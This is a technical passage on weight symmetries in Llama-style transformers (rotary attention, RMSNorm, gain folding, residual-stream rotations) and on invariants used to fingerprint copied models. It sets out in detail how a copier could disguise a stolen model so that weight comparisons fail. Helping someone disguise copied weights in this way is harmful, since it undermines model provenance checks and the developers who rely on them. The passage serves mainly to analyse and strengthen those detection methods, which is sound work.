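The matrix $C$ from the introduction, with rows $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, can serve as $M$ in a head of width 2. The query $(1, 0)$ and the key $(1, 1)$ have dot product 1. The query becomes $(1,0)\,C = (2, 1)$, the key becomes $(1,1)\,C^{-\top} = (0, 1)$, and their dot product is still 1.

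If a model adds bias vectors to its queries and keys, these must change in the same way as the weights, to $b_Q M$ and $b_K M^{-\top}$. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, also shows that the key bias has no effect in this setting. It adds the same number to all of a token's scores, and the softmax cancels it, so a copier could set the key bias to anything. With rotary encoding, the added number depends on the distance between the tokens, so the key bias does have an effect.

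### What rotary encoding leaves

Rotary encoding puts the rotation $R_{s-t}$ between the query and key matrices. Suppose someone multiplies the query matrix by $M$ and the key matrix by $M'$. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have full rank, every product $W_Q R_\tau W_K^{\top}$ stays the same exactly when

$$M R_\tau M'^{\top} = R_\tau \quad \text{for every offset } \tau.$$

At offset zero the rotation is the identity, so $M' = M^{-\top}$, as before. Substituting this into the condition gives

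$$M R_\tau = R_\tau M \quad \text{for every offset } \tau.$$

Only matrices that commute with all the rotations are still allowed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives this argument, but with a small gap at offset zero, where a token is compared with itself and the score $xAx^{\top}$ depends only on the symmetric part of $A$. Using offsets 1 and 2 instead closes the gap and gives the same condition.

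To see which matrices commute, divide $M$ into 2 by 2 blocks, one for each combination of two coordinate pairs. A block linking two different pairs would have to convert a rotation at one rate into a rotation at another rate, and only the zero block does that. A block linking a pair to itself must commute with rotations of the plane, so it has the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & -b \\ b & a \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (a, b) \neq (0, 0).$$

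This is a rotation combined with a scaling by $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. A head of width 128 has 64 pairs with two free numbers each, so rotary encoding reduces the free parameters in the query-key transformation from 16,384 to 128. *Power law graph attention* (2026) describes the algebra as classical and credits earlier work with applying it to rotary attention.

In the small example, placing the quarter-turn matrix $S$ from the introduction between the query and the key gives an original score of $(1,0)\,S\,(1,1)^{\top} = -1$. After the change by $C$, the score is $(2,1)\,S\,(0,1)^{\top} = -2$, so $C$ has altered the function. With $M = 2Q$, where $Q$ is the 53-degree rotation from the introduction, the query becomes $(1.2, 1.6)$, the key becomes $(-0.1, 0.7)$, and the score is again $-1$.

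The result requires each pair of coordinates to rotate at a different rate, as in standard rotary encoding. Yao and colleagues note that if $m$ pairs shared a rate, the commuting matrices could mix them and would have $2m^2$ free parameters instead of $2m$. Some designs leave part of each head unrotated, and any invertible matrix can mix those coordinates.

Comparisons of raw weights can still fail completely after the reduction from 16,384 numbers to 128. Rotating every pair by a quarter turn in both the query and key matrices changes each pair of entries $(a, b)$ to $(b, -a)$, and the dot product of the old and new pairs is zero. The cosine between the old and new query matrices is therefore exactly 0, and the same is true of the keys. Applying this symmetry causes no rounding in the stored weights, because it only changes the numbers' positions and signs. Quarter turns between value and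 output have the same effect on the other two matrices.

The simplest remaining transformation multiplies a head's query matrix by $c$ and divides its key matrix by $c$. *Same Function, Different Gradients* applied such scalings to real models, including a Llama-style one with 1.1 billion weights, and found the predictions unchanged. It also found that, in eight public models, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the norms of paired matrices. An extreme factor would therefore be noticeable from the norms, but a rotation would not, because it leaves them unchanged.

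### Heads that share a key

In grouped-query attention, if someone changes a shared key matrix by $M^{-\top}$, every query head in the group needs the same $M$:

$$W_K^{(g)} \to W_K^{(g)} M_g^{-\top}, \qquad W_Q^{(i)} \to W_Q^{(i)} M_g \quad \text{for all } i \text{ with } c(i) = g.$$

Values work the same way, with one $N_g$ on the shared value matrix and $N_g^{-1}$ on the output rows of every query head in the group. The number of independent matrices is therefore the number of key-value heads. These are the free numbers between queries and keys in one layer with 32 query heads of width 128:

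| Key heads | Without rotary encoding | With rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 524,288 | 4,096 |
| 8, as in Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072 | 1,024 |

The value-output pairs of Llama-3.1-8B add $8 \times 16{,}384 = 131{,}072$ continuous degrees of freedom per attention layer, more than 99% of the layer's total of 132,096. The whole model has about 4.2 million, equal to 0.05% of the number of weights.

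Grouping also limits how heads can be renumbered. The four query heads in each group must stay with their shared key, so a copier can reorder only the eight groups and the four heads within each group. That leaves $8! \times (4!)^8 \approx 4.4 \times 10^{15}$ orders, far fewer than $32!$ but still too many to try one by one.

### Query-key normalization

Some newer models, such as Qwen3, apply RMSNorm to each head's query and key vectors before the rotary encoding. All the query heads in a layer share one gain, and all the key heads share another. This normalization changes the set of query-key symmetries but leaves the value-output symmetry intact.

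Normalization cancels any positive factor, apart from a tiny effect from the constant under the root, so a copier can rescale a single query head or key head without compensating anywhere else. With 32 query heads and 8 key heads, this gives 40 independent scale factors.

Scaling coordinate pairs by different amounts in the weight matrices no longer preserves the attention scores, because it would change the root mean square by an amount that depends on the token. However, multiplying both of a pair's entries in the query gain by a nonzero number and dividing the matching entries in the key gain by the same number still leaves every score unchanged. Since all heads share the gains, this adds only 64 free scaling factors for the whole layer.

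Rotations commute with the normalization, whose scaling factor depends only on a vector's length, but they do not generally commute with the gain that follows. For example, suppose the gain multiplies a pair's coordinates by 1 and 2. It leaves $(1, 0)$ unchanged, but if $Q$ first rotates that vector to $(0.6, 0.8)$, the gain produces $(0.6, 1.6)$, which has a different length. Rotation through an arbitrary angle is a symmetry only if the query gain and the key gain each have equal entries for that pair, which training does not enforce. Otherwise, each group of heads can be rotated independently only by half turns. Quarter turns are also possible if they are applied to all heads together and the two gain entries are swapped.

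For typical gains, the normalization reduces the continuous degrees of freedom between queries and keys from 1,024 per layer to $40 + 64 = 104$.

### DeepSeek's compressed attention

DeepSeek's models reduce the memory used for past tokens in another way. In DeepSeek-V3, each layer compresses a token to 512 numbers and normalizes them, and each of 128 heads reconstructs its own key and value, each of width 128, from the result. All the heads also share a separate key of width 64 that carries the rotary position encoding, which is not applied to the reconstructed keys. Each head adds the dot products for its reconstructed key and the shared key to get its score.

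Separating the query and key into unrotated and rotary parts restores, in the unrotated part, the freedom that rotary encoding removes. Any invertible 128 by 128 matrix can be applied to a head's unrotated key if a compensating change is made to its unrotated query. This gives each head 16,384 free parameters, and the same freedom between value and output gives it another 16,384. The rotary key is shared across heads and allows one rotation and one scaling for each of its 32 coordinate pairs, which gives 64 free parameters for the whole layer. Each of these changes requires a compensating change to every head's rotary query.

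The compression allows another hidden transformation, between the matrix that compresses a token and the matrices that expand it. Because of the normalization between them, only orthogonal matrices cancel there (up to an overall scale), and in general only after gain folding. Any invertible 512 by 512 matrix would cancel without the normalization. Normalization imposes the same restriction in the residual stream.

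### Completeness theorems for attention

For attention without rotary encoding, mathematicians have proved that the list above is complete. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, consider two attention modules with the same number of heads that give the same output on every sequence of every length. Their theorem states that renumbering heads and inserting invertible matrices, one between query and key and one between value and output in each head, turns one module into the other. It has three conditions:

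- The head width is no larger than the model width.
- In every head, $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ and $W_V W_O$ have the full rank that the head width allows.
- No two heads of the same module have the same $W_Q W_K^{\top}$.

The proof subtracts one module from the other, which produces a single module that has twice as many heads and always outputs zero. Tran, Vo and colleagues first show that heads with different products $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ cannot cancel each other. Every head in one module must therefore have a partner in the other with the same $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ and the same $W_V W_O$. The proof then uses the standard linear algebra result that two full-rank factorizations of the same matrix differ only by an invertible matrix in the middle.

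Weights that violate the conditions allow additional transformations. Two heads with the same $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ average the tokens identically, so they act as one head with values of width 256, and any invertible 256 by 256 matrix can mix those values. If a head's output rows are all zero, its query, key and value matrices can be anything. Randomly chosen weights violate the conditions with probability zero, but pruning a head, for example, violates them.

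The 2026 paper by Tran, Bui and colleagues extends the result to rotary encoding. Each head now has a family of products $W_Q R_n W_K^{\top}$, one for each offset $n$, with only the symmetric part counted at offset zero. The theorem requires that

- every member of every family is nonzero,
- no two heads of a module have the same family, and
- all query, key, value and output matrices have full rank.

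Two modules that compute the same function then have the same number of heads and differ only by a renumbering of the heads, the commuting matrices between query and key, and any invertible matrices between value and output. The proof multiplies out the softmax denominators, which leaves a sum of exponentials with polynomial factors, and this sum must be zero for every input.

Both theorems assume a separate key head for every query head, but a short argument extends them to grouped queries. If each query head gets its own copy of the key and value matrices it uses, the theorem gives an $M_i$ and an $N_i$ for each head. For the new keys and values to be shared again, heads in the same group must have the same $M_i$ and $N_i$. The argument assumes that no two key heads span the same subspace, which is again true of almost all weights. The attention formula in both theorems also has no causal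 mask, whereas Llama masks future tokens. The mask doesn't affect the cancellations, so the listed changes are still symmetries, but proving that the list is complete for masked attention needs a further step.

Neither theorem covers a whole model. The 2024 paper gives only a sufficient condition for two weight settings to agree on a full transformer block. The 2026 paper reports no existing work that gives a complete list of symmetries across the layers of a deep model. But Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, claim to give one for a family that includes LLaMA and Qwen. They take the product of the individual layers' symmetries and count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million weights.

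That number matches the count for attention alone. With 12 layers of 12 heads and two invertible $64 \times 64$ matrices per head, the count is $12 \times 12 \times 2 \times 64^2 = 1{,}179{,}648$. But LLaMA's feed-forward blocks also have the up-down scaling, with one continuous parameter per neuron, so an attention-only list is incomplete for LLaMA. Wang and Wang also tested GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion weights. Transformations on their list preserved the outputs to machine precision, and the others they tried caused large errors. These tests confirm the symmetries on the list but can't rule out additional ones, because they covered only a selection of other transformations.

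### Checking published lists

Papers describe the query-key symmetry differently, and some descriptions are wrong for the models in dispute. Zhao and colleagues allow any invertible matrix, which is correct for the original attention formula they analyse. In *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, François and Ravera (2026) allow only orthogonal matrices, because they multiply the query and key by the same matrix. This is too narrow for models without rotary encoding, where the key can be multiplied by the inverse transpose of the query's matrix instead. It is too broad for rotary models, because most orthogonal matrices mix the coordinate pairs. François and Ravera leave position encoding out of their formulas but acknowledge that the encoding constrains the symmetry.

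Morrow correctly derives that, in models with both rotary encoding and grouped queries, the count of free query-key numbers per layer is the number of key heads times the head width. Llama-2-70B uses rotary encoding and has 8 key heads of width 128, so the count should be 1,024. Morrow's worked example gives 131,072 because it leaves out the rotary encoding.

The fingerprinting paper *HuRef* lists any invertible query-key matrix among the function-preserving changes that could disguise a copied model, but the LLaMA models in its experiments use rotary encoding, which permits only a few of these matrices. The fingerprint is still invariant under the permitted changes, because a quantity that stays the same under every invertible matrix also stays the same under those few. However, it may miss real differences between models that no function-preserving change could have produced.

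Tests on disguised copies are more vulnerable, because inserting a random invertible matrix between the queries and keys of a Llama model damages the model, and the result could not pass as a working copy. Likewise, the rescaled copy of Llama-2-7B in *Ghost in the Transformer* computes the same function as the original only if the changes to its queries and keys rotated and scaled each rotary pair separately.

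## Rotations of the residual stream and the role of normalization

The symmetries described so far cancel within a single block. They leave the residual stream unchanged, so the embedding and unembedding matrices of a copy still match the original. Someone can disguise those matrices too by changing the coordinates of the stream. This replaces the stream $X$ with $XT$, where $T$ is an invertible matrix of the model's full width, and every matrix connected to the stream has to change with it.

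### Why every layer needs the same change

A block computes an output $B$ from the stream $X$ and adds it, giving $X + B$. If the stream arrives as $XT$, the block has to output $BT$, so that the sum is $(X+B)T$ and the next block receives the stream in the same new coordinates. If the block used a different matrix $T'$ for its output, no later matrix could in general recover $X+B$ from the sum $XT + BT'$. The *skip connection*, the path that carries $X$ past the block, therefore requires the whole model to use one matrix $T$. For this reason, *ConQuR* (2026) and *PrismQuant* (2026), two methods for running models with fewer bits per number, each apply a single rotation to the entire stream.

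Without normalization, the change to each matrix depends only on whether it writes to or reads from the residual stream. The embedding, attention output and down matrices write to the stream, so they are multiplied by $T$ on the right. The query, key, value, gate, up and unembedding matrices read from it, as does the router in a mixture-of-experts model, so they are multiplied by $T^{-1}$ on the left. If a block adds a bias vector to the stream, that vector is also multiplied by $T$ on the right, while biases inside the block stay the same.

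### What passes through RMSNorm

The normalization at the start of each block restricts the choice of $T$. Let $N(x) = x/\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ denote the division alone. A reading matrix $W$ then receives $N(x)\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$.

A signed permutation $S$ can always be moved through RMSNorm by reordering the gains. It doesn't change the root mean square, and $S^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(g)\,S$ is a diagonal matrix with the same gains in a new order, because each sign flip acts on a gain twice and cancels. The copier therefore reorders the entries of all 65 gain vectors of Llama-3.1-8B when transforming the matrices. At width 4,096 there are $2^{4096} \times 4{,}096!$ signed permutations, a number with more than 14,000 digits. Like quarter turns in attention, they cause no rounding in the stored weights.

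Multiplying the whole stream by a number $c$ leaves the output almost unchanged. The copier multiplies the writing matrices by $c$, and the division in the normalization cancels it, so the reading matrices can stay the same. The cancellation is not exact because of the small constant under the root. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on detecting copied models, shows that this constant must become $c^2$ times larger for the output to stay exactly the same. But the constant is a configuration setting, not a weight. If it stays at $10^{-5}$, the effect depends on the size of the stream. With a very large $c$, a token vector with a root mean square of 1 comes out of the normalization five millionths longer than before, but one with a root mean square of 0.01 comes out about 5% longer.

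Normalization rules out a change of basis $T$ that stretches some directions more than others. The matrix $C$ from the introduction, for example, sends $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$, which is $\sqrt5$ times as long, but leaves $(0,1)$ unchanged. Normalization would then shrink the first vector more than before and the second by the same amount as before. The reading matrix is the same for every token, so it can't undo a factor that varies between tokens. By the definition of RMSNorm, if the reading matrix has rank two or more, $T$ has to multiply all lengths by the same factor, so it must be an orthogonal matrix times a number. *DOTResize* (2025), a compression method that uses more general matrices, factors each one into an orthogonal and a triangular part and sends only the orthogonal part through the normalization.

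### The dispute over rotations

The remaining candidates are the orthogonal matrices that are not signed permutations. Papers on this subject usually call all orthogonal matrices rotations, even those that include a reflection.

Two papers on detecting copied models disagree about whether rotating the residual stream can, in general, preserve a model's output. Theorem 4.3 of *AWM* states that signed permutations, with an optional overall scaling, can pass through RMSNorm. *AWM* concludes after the proof, in Appendix B.3, that other rotations generally cannot, so its algorithm corrects only for reordering and sign flips. Zhu and colleagues, in their Appendix F, list rotation of the stream among six transformations that preserve a Llama model's output. If they are right, a copier can use a rotation that the *AWM* algorithm doesn't correct for.

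The argument in *AWM* against a general rotation $Q$ has four steps:

1. A change to a block's input has to pass through every operation in the block and come out in the same form.
2. Normalization is one of those operations. When its input changes from $x$ to $xQ$, its output must therefore be the old output multiplied by $Q$.
3. Since $Q$ does not change the root mean square, the new gain $g'$ has to satisfy $Q\,\mathrm{diag}(g') = \mathrm{diag}(g)\,Q$, which means $\mathrm{diag}(g') = Q^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(g)\,Q$.
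4. RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own number, so it has no place for a matrix with entries off the diagonal, and $Q^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(g)\,Q$ generally has such entries.

Two coordinates are enough to see the last step. Take gains of 2 and 1 and a turn of 45 degrees:

$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q^{\top}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

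The rotated gain mixes the two coordinates. No ordinary gain can reproduce its effect, because the required values would depend on the token. For $x = (1, 7)$, gains of 1.125 and 0.833 would give the required output, but $x = (7, 1)$ would need gains of 1.875 and 2.167.

Steps 3 and 4 are correct, except that a rotation mixing only two coordinates meets the condition if those coordinates have the same gain in all 65 normalizations. The mistake is in step 1. Proposition 4.2 of *AWM* proves that if every operation in a block passes a change along, the whole block does too. The argument against rotations needs the converse, that a block can pass a change along only if each of its operations does, and this is false. The normalization's output goes straight into the reading matrices, which the copier can edit, so the vector between them can look different as long as the product is right.

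*AWM*'s own definition of a manipulation allows for this. Under that definition, a copier can multiply the query and key matrices by other matrices on both sides and adjust the gains to match, and a rotation requires no other change to those matrices. Theorem 4.3 remains true, because its claim is only that signed permutations and scalings pass.

### Gain folding

To rotate the stream, the copier first multiplies each gain into the matrices that follow it and sets the gain to one. This step is gain folding, and it changes nothing in the output, because $N(x)\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,W$ is the same product whether the program or the copier multiplies the last two factors. The normalization then consists of the division alone, and

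$$N(xQ) = N(x)\,Q$$

for every orthogonal $Q$, because rotating a vector does not change its length. The small constant under the root causes no trouble here, since the number it is added to stays the same. If the folded reading matrix is then multiplied by $Q^{\top}$, the rotation cancels:

$$N(xQ)\;Q^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(g)\,W = N(x)\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,W.$$

In the two-coordinate example, let the reading matrix be a single column with entries 1 and 1. For $x = (1, 7)$, the root mean square is 5, so the normalized vector is $(0.2, 1.4)$. Applying the gains gives $(0.4, 1.4)$, and multiplying by the column gives 1.8. Folding the gains into the column changes its entries to 2 and 1, and multiplying by $Q^{\top}$ then changes them to $3/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$. The rotated stream is $(8, 6)/\sqrt2$, which still has a root mean square of 5 and normalizes to $(1.6, 1.2)/\sqrt2$. Multiplying this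 by the new column gives the same output, $(4.8 - 1.2)/2 = 1.8$.

The changes for a complete Llama-type model are as follows, where $g_a$, $g_f$ and $g_o$ are the gains before attention, the feed-forward block and the unembedding.

| Weights | Signed permutation $S$ | Any rotation $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding $E$ | $ES$ | $EQ$ |
| Each gain | Reordered | Set to one |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | $S^{\top}W$ | $Q^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(g_a)\,W$ |
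| $W_{\text{gate}}$, $W_{\text{up}}$ | $S^{\top}W$ | $Q^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(g_f)\,W$ |
| $W_O$, $W_{\text{down}}$ | $WS$ | $WQ$ |
| Unembedding $W_U$ | $S^{\top}W_U$ | $Q^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(g_o)\,W_U$ |

A model in which all 65 gain vectors consist of ones would look odd, but the copier doesn't have to leave them that way. Zhu and colleagues use a more general version in which the new gain $g'$ can be any vector without zeros and the reading matrix becomes $\mathrm{diag}(g')^{-1}Q^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(g)\,W$. A copier could therefore install the gains of an unrelated model. After that, a mismatch between the gains of two models is no evidence that they are independent. (The same freedom defeats the products of weight matrices that *HuRef* compares, because they leave the gains out.)

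Zhu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that the output stays the same. This is correct for the residual stream, but two details of the proof need correcting for Llama. The proof divides by the standard deviation of the token vector's coordinates, which a rotation can change, whereas Llama divides by the root mean square. The proof's attention formula also has a single head and no rotary encoding, so it allows any full-width orthogonal matrix between queries and keys, far more than Llama permits. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) states that a rotation of the stream preserves the function once the gains are folded, and that an unfolded gain prevents this unless all its entries are equal.

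The rotation has $4{,}096 \times 4{,}095 / 2 = 8{,}386{,}560$ free parameters at width 4,096, about twice as many as the attention symmetries of all 32 layers combined. Adding the attention symmetries, the feed-forward scalings and the free choice of gains brings the total to about 13.3 million for Llama-3.1-8B, or 0.17% of its weights. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, similarly counted 201 million for the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, allowing any invertible matrix between queries and keys. The same formula gives about 118 million if only matrices compatible with rotary encoding are allowed.

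These are small fractions of the weights, but a rotation changes nearly every number in the file. Each matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has the residual stream as its input or output, so the rotation changes all of them. If the copier picks the rotation at random, the cosine between all the old matrices and all the new ones averages zero, with a standard deviation of at most $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. The cosine between independently trained models is about the same.

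### Rotated models in practice

Researchers who compress models had been rotating residual streams since early 2024. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that multiplying the residual stream of a transformer with plain RMSNorm by any orthogonal matrix leaves the output unchanged, provided the weights are adjusted to match. They called this *computational invariance*. They used it to align the stream's least important directions with individual coordinates, then deleted those coordinates. Deleting 25% of the coordinates raised the perplexity of Llama-2-70B from 3.32 to 4.60. They report perplexities for modified models only after deletion, so these numbers don't show the effect of rotation alone.

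Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *QuaRot*. They wanted to store and run Llama-2 models with very few bits per number, which is difficult when a few coordinates of the stream are much larger than the rest. A rotation spreads those large values over all coordinates. They folded the gains, rotated the stream with a Hadamard matrix (an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same magnitude) and rounded the weights, the activations and the stored keys and values to eight bits. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.50 for the 7B model, from 4.88 to 4.90 for the 13B and from 3.32 to 3.33 for the 70B.

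Those differences combine the effects of the rotation and of eight-bit rounding, which is coarser than the 16-bit storage of a normal release. Unless the two effects cancel, the rotation alone worsens the result by at most a few hundredths of a point. Some rounding error is unavoidable, because every rotated weight is a weighted sum of up to 4,096 old ones and has to be rounded again. Rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can change a number by up to 0.4%.

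Zhu and colleagues also measured the difference between the outputs of Llama-2-7B and its fine-tuned descendant Vicuna, which was $-10.874$ on a logarithmic scale both before and after they rotated Vicuna. For Llama-2-7B and its own rotated copy, they report a difference of exactly zero. 16-bit arithmetic would normally leave some discrepancy, so the perplexities in *QuaRot* are more informative about rounding.

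Numerical precision matters more when someone calculates the rotation from data. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos and colleagues derived their rotations from the directions in which the residual stream varied most. When they removed 30% of the coordinates, calculating the rotations in single instead of double precision raised the perplexity of Llama-2-70B from 5.42 to 8.75, but that of OPT-66B hardly changed, from 9.95 to 9.99. The increase for Llama could have come from a matrix that was not quite orthogonal or from a poor choice of directions to delete, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Someone who only wants to disguise a copied model can avoid the second problem by drawing the rotation at random. Bento and Seabra dealt with the first by computing their rotations and multiplying them into the weights in 32-bit arithmetic.

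Disguising a model by rotating its residual stream also takes little compute. Modifying Llama-2-70B with *QuaRot* took Ashkboos and colleagues five minutes on a single GPU. Their full method adds some rotations at run time, but the rotation of the residual stream is entirely in the weights. *SpinQuant* (2024), which learns its rotations, has a version that replaces the original weights with rotated ones and needs no extra steps at run time.

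However, a copier who followed the published *QuaRot* recipe would leave a trace. The recipe multiplies a standard Hadamard matrix by random signs, so an investigator could apply the standard matrix to the original embedding and find the columns of the suspect model's embedding, up to sign. A random orthogonal matrix has no such pattern and also works in *QuaRot*, but the results after rounding to four bits are somewhat worse. The 7B model had a perplexity of 7.45 with random matrices and 6.10 with Hadamard matrices, and the 70B model had 4.07 and 3.79.

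### Architectures that limit rotation

LayerNorm, used in older transformers, subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing. Subtracting the mean turns the vector $(5, 5)$ into zero. The quarter turn $S$ from the introduction changes $(5, 5)$ to $(5, -5)$, which already has a mean of zero, so the subtraction leaves it unchanged. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. A rotation can pass through LayerNorm only if it maps the all-ones vector to itself or its negative. Reordering the coordinates does this, but flipping the signs of only some of them does not, so signed permutations always pass through RMSNorm but not always through LayerNorm.

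Van Nierop counts $(d-1)(d-2)/2$ free parameters for rotations under LayerNorm at width $d$. At width 4,096 this is 8,382,465, only 4,095 fewer than under RMSNorm. A copier can remove this restriction with the method in *SliceGPT*, which changes the embedding and all the matrices that write to the stream so that the stream always has mean zero. LayerNorm then has no mean to subtract, so RMSNorm can replace it and every rotation is available. The copy must then run RMSNorm, so it no longer has the original's architecture.

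*Normalization after a block.* Some newer models normalize a block's output before adding it to the stream. OLMo 2, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), does this instead of normalizing the input, and Gemma-2 does both. In these models the attention block contributes $N(ZW_O)\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$, where $Z$ is the heads' output. The gain is the last operation before the addition, so there is no matrix after it to fold it into. It can't be folded into $W_O$ either, because the gain makes some outputs longer than others, and $N$, which comes after $W_O$, would remove those differences in length.

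The condition from *AWM* then applies. The rotated contribution must equal $N(ZW_O)\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,Q$, which is possible only if $Q^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(g)\,Q$ is diagonal, apart from irrelevant signs. Signed permutations still satisfy this condition, but a general rotation would damage the model. Huawei's Pangu models also have normalizations after their blocks. *Pangu Light* (2025) replaces each of these with a fixed scaling, but this is an approximation because the real normalization divides by a different number for every token. A copier who did the same before rotating would therefore change the output somewhat.

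Weight names don't reliably show which design a model has. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) warns that Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2 all contain a normalization called "post_attention_layernorm". In Llama and Qwen it normalizes the input of the feed-forward block, so its gain can be folded, while in Gemma-2 it normalizes the output of attention. The study checked this by summing the blocks' contributions to the residual stream. For Gemma-2, the sum was wrong by a median of 94% using the blocks' raw outputs, but correct to eight parts in a hundred million using the normalized outputs.

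*Tied embeddings.* When one matrix serves as both embedding and unembedding, as in the smaller Llama-3.2 models, all the normalization gains can still be folded except the final one, $g_o$. Folding $g_o$ and rotating by $Q$ would make the embedding $EQ$ and the unembedding $Q^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(g_o)E^{\top}$, which are transposes of each other only if the final gains are all one. If the final normalization keeps its gains, the rotation can mix only coordinates whose final gains are equal.

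Tied embeddings still leave some freedom to rotate the residual stream, because rounding makes many gains exactly equal. The bfloat16 format has only 128 values between one power of two and the next. If the 2,048 final gains of Llama-3.2-1B all fell within one such interval, at least 15,360 free rotation parameters would remain, compared with about 2.1 million without tying. A copier who wants all 2.1 million can store the embedding and unembedding as two separate matrices, but this adds about 263 million weights to a model of roughly 1.2 billion and is easy to notice.

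The skip connections in an unmodified architecture prevent each layer from having a different rotation, but an extra matrix in each connection makes this possible. If one block works in coordinates rotated by $Q_1$ and the next by $Q_2$, the skip connection between them has to multiply the stream by $Q_1^{\top}Q_2$. *SliceGPT* and *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) both add these matrices because a rotation chosen for each block allows better compression. The matrices can't be merged into existing weights, since the skip connection has none. In Llama-3.1-8B, 64 of them at full width would add about 1.07 billion weights, or 13%, and would appear in any list of the model's weights.

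## Products of weight matrices that cancel the transformations

An investigator who knows which transformations a copier could have applied doesn't need to find out which ones the copier chose. It is enough to compute something that none of them changes. A function $I$ of the weights is an invariant under a group $G$ of symmetries if

$$I(g\cdot\theta) = I(\theta) \quad \text{for all } g \in G \text{ and all } \theta.$$

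An invariant always belongs to a particular list of symmetries, and a transformation missing from the list may change it. (The word has a second use. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) calls the function-preserving transformation itself an invariant.)

Most transformations in a transformer multiply one matrix by an invertible matrix and a neighbouring matrix by its inverse, so multiplying the two neighbours in the right order cancels the transformation. For example, $W_V N$ times $N^{-1} W_O$ is $W_V W_O$ for any invertible $N$. The input and output of this product are both in the residual stream, so a rotation $Q$ of the stream still changes it to $Q^{\top} W_V W_O\, Q$. Cancelling $Q$ as well requires extending the product at both ends until its outer dimensions are ones that no symmetry changes. The vocabulary dimension of the embedding matrix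 is one, because each row belongs to a token with a known text. A product that starts and ends with embedding matrices, with the vocabulary dimension on the outside, is therefore unchanged by both $N$ and $Q$.

### The three terms in HuRef

Zeng and colleagues built three such chains for each layer. Let $E_0$ contain the embedding rows of $K$ chosen tokens, and let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the two matrices of a plain feed-forward block. The terms are

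$$H_{QK} = E_0 W_Q W_K^{\top} E_0^{\top}, \qquad H_{VO} = E_0 W_V W_O E_0^{\top}, \qquad H_{FF} = E_0 W_1 W_2 E_0^{\top}.$$

Suppose that the copier rotates the stream by $Q$, inserts an invertible $M$ between queries and keys and an invertible $N$ between values and outputs, and reorders the neurons by $P$. Leave the gains aside for now. The first term becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
&(E_0 Q)\,(Q^{\top} W_Q M)\,(Q^{\top} W_K M^{-\top})^{\top}\,(E_0 Q)^{\top} \\
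&\quad = E_0\,(QQ^{\top})\,W_Q\,(M M^{-1})\,W_K^{\top}\,(QQ^{\top})\,E_0^{\top} \\
&\quad = E_0 W_Q W_K^{\top} E_0^{\top}.
\end{aligned}$$

The other two work the same way:

$$\begin{aligned}
(E_0 Q)(Q^{\top} W_V N)(N^{-1} W_O Q)(Q^{\top} E_0^{\top}) &= E_0 W_V W_O E_0^{\top}, \\
(E_0 Q)(Q^{\top} W_1 P)(P^{\top} W_2 Q)(Q^{\top} E_0^{\top}) &= E_0 W_1 W_2 E_0^{\top}.
\end{aligned}$$

*HuRef* allows only a permutation in place of $Q$, but the calculation uses nothing except $QQ^{\top} = I$, so it holds for every rotation.

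Here is a case with two tokens, a stream of width 2 and one head of width 2:

$$E_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},\quad W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad H_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 1 & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Swap the two coordinates of the stream and insert the matrix $C$ from the introduction between query and key. The weights become

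$$E_0' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad W_Q' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix},\quad W_K' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying them out gives the same $H_{QK}$ as before.

In a model with many heads, $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ is the sum of the heads' separate products, so renumbering the heads doesn't affect it either. In grouped-query attention, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have different widths, so they can't be multiplied directly. The natural extension is to repeat each shared key matrix once for every query head that uses it, and to do the same with the value matrices.

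Later methods handle the outer sides without embeddings. Wang and colleagues and *SELF* (2025) form products from the attention matrices alone and take their singular values, which don't change under a rotation on either side. *SELF* also uses eigenvalues.

### Tokens, layers and scores

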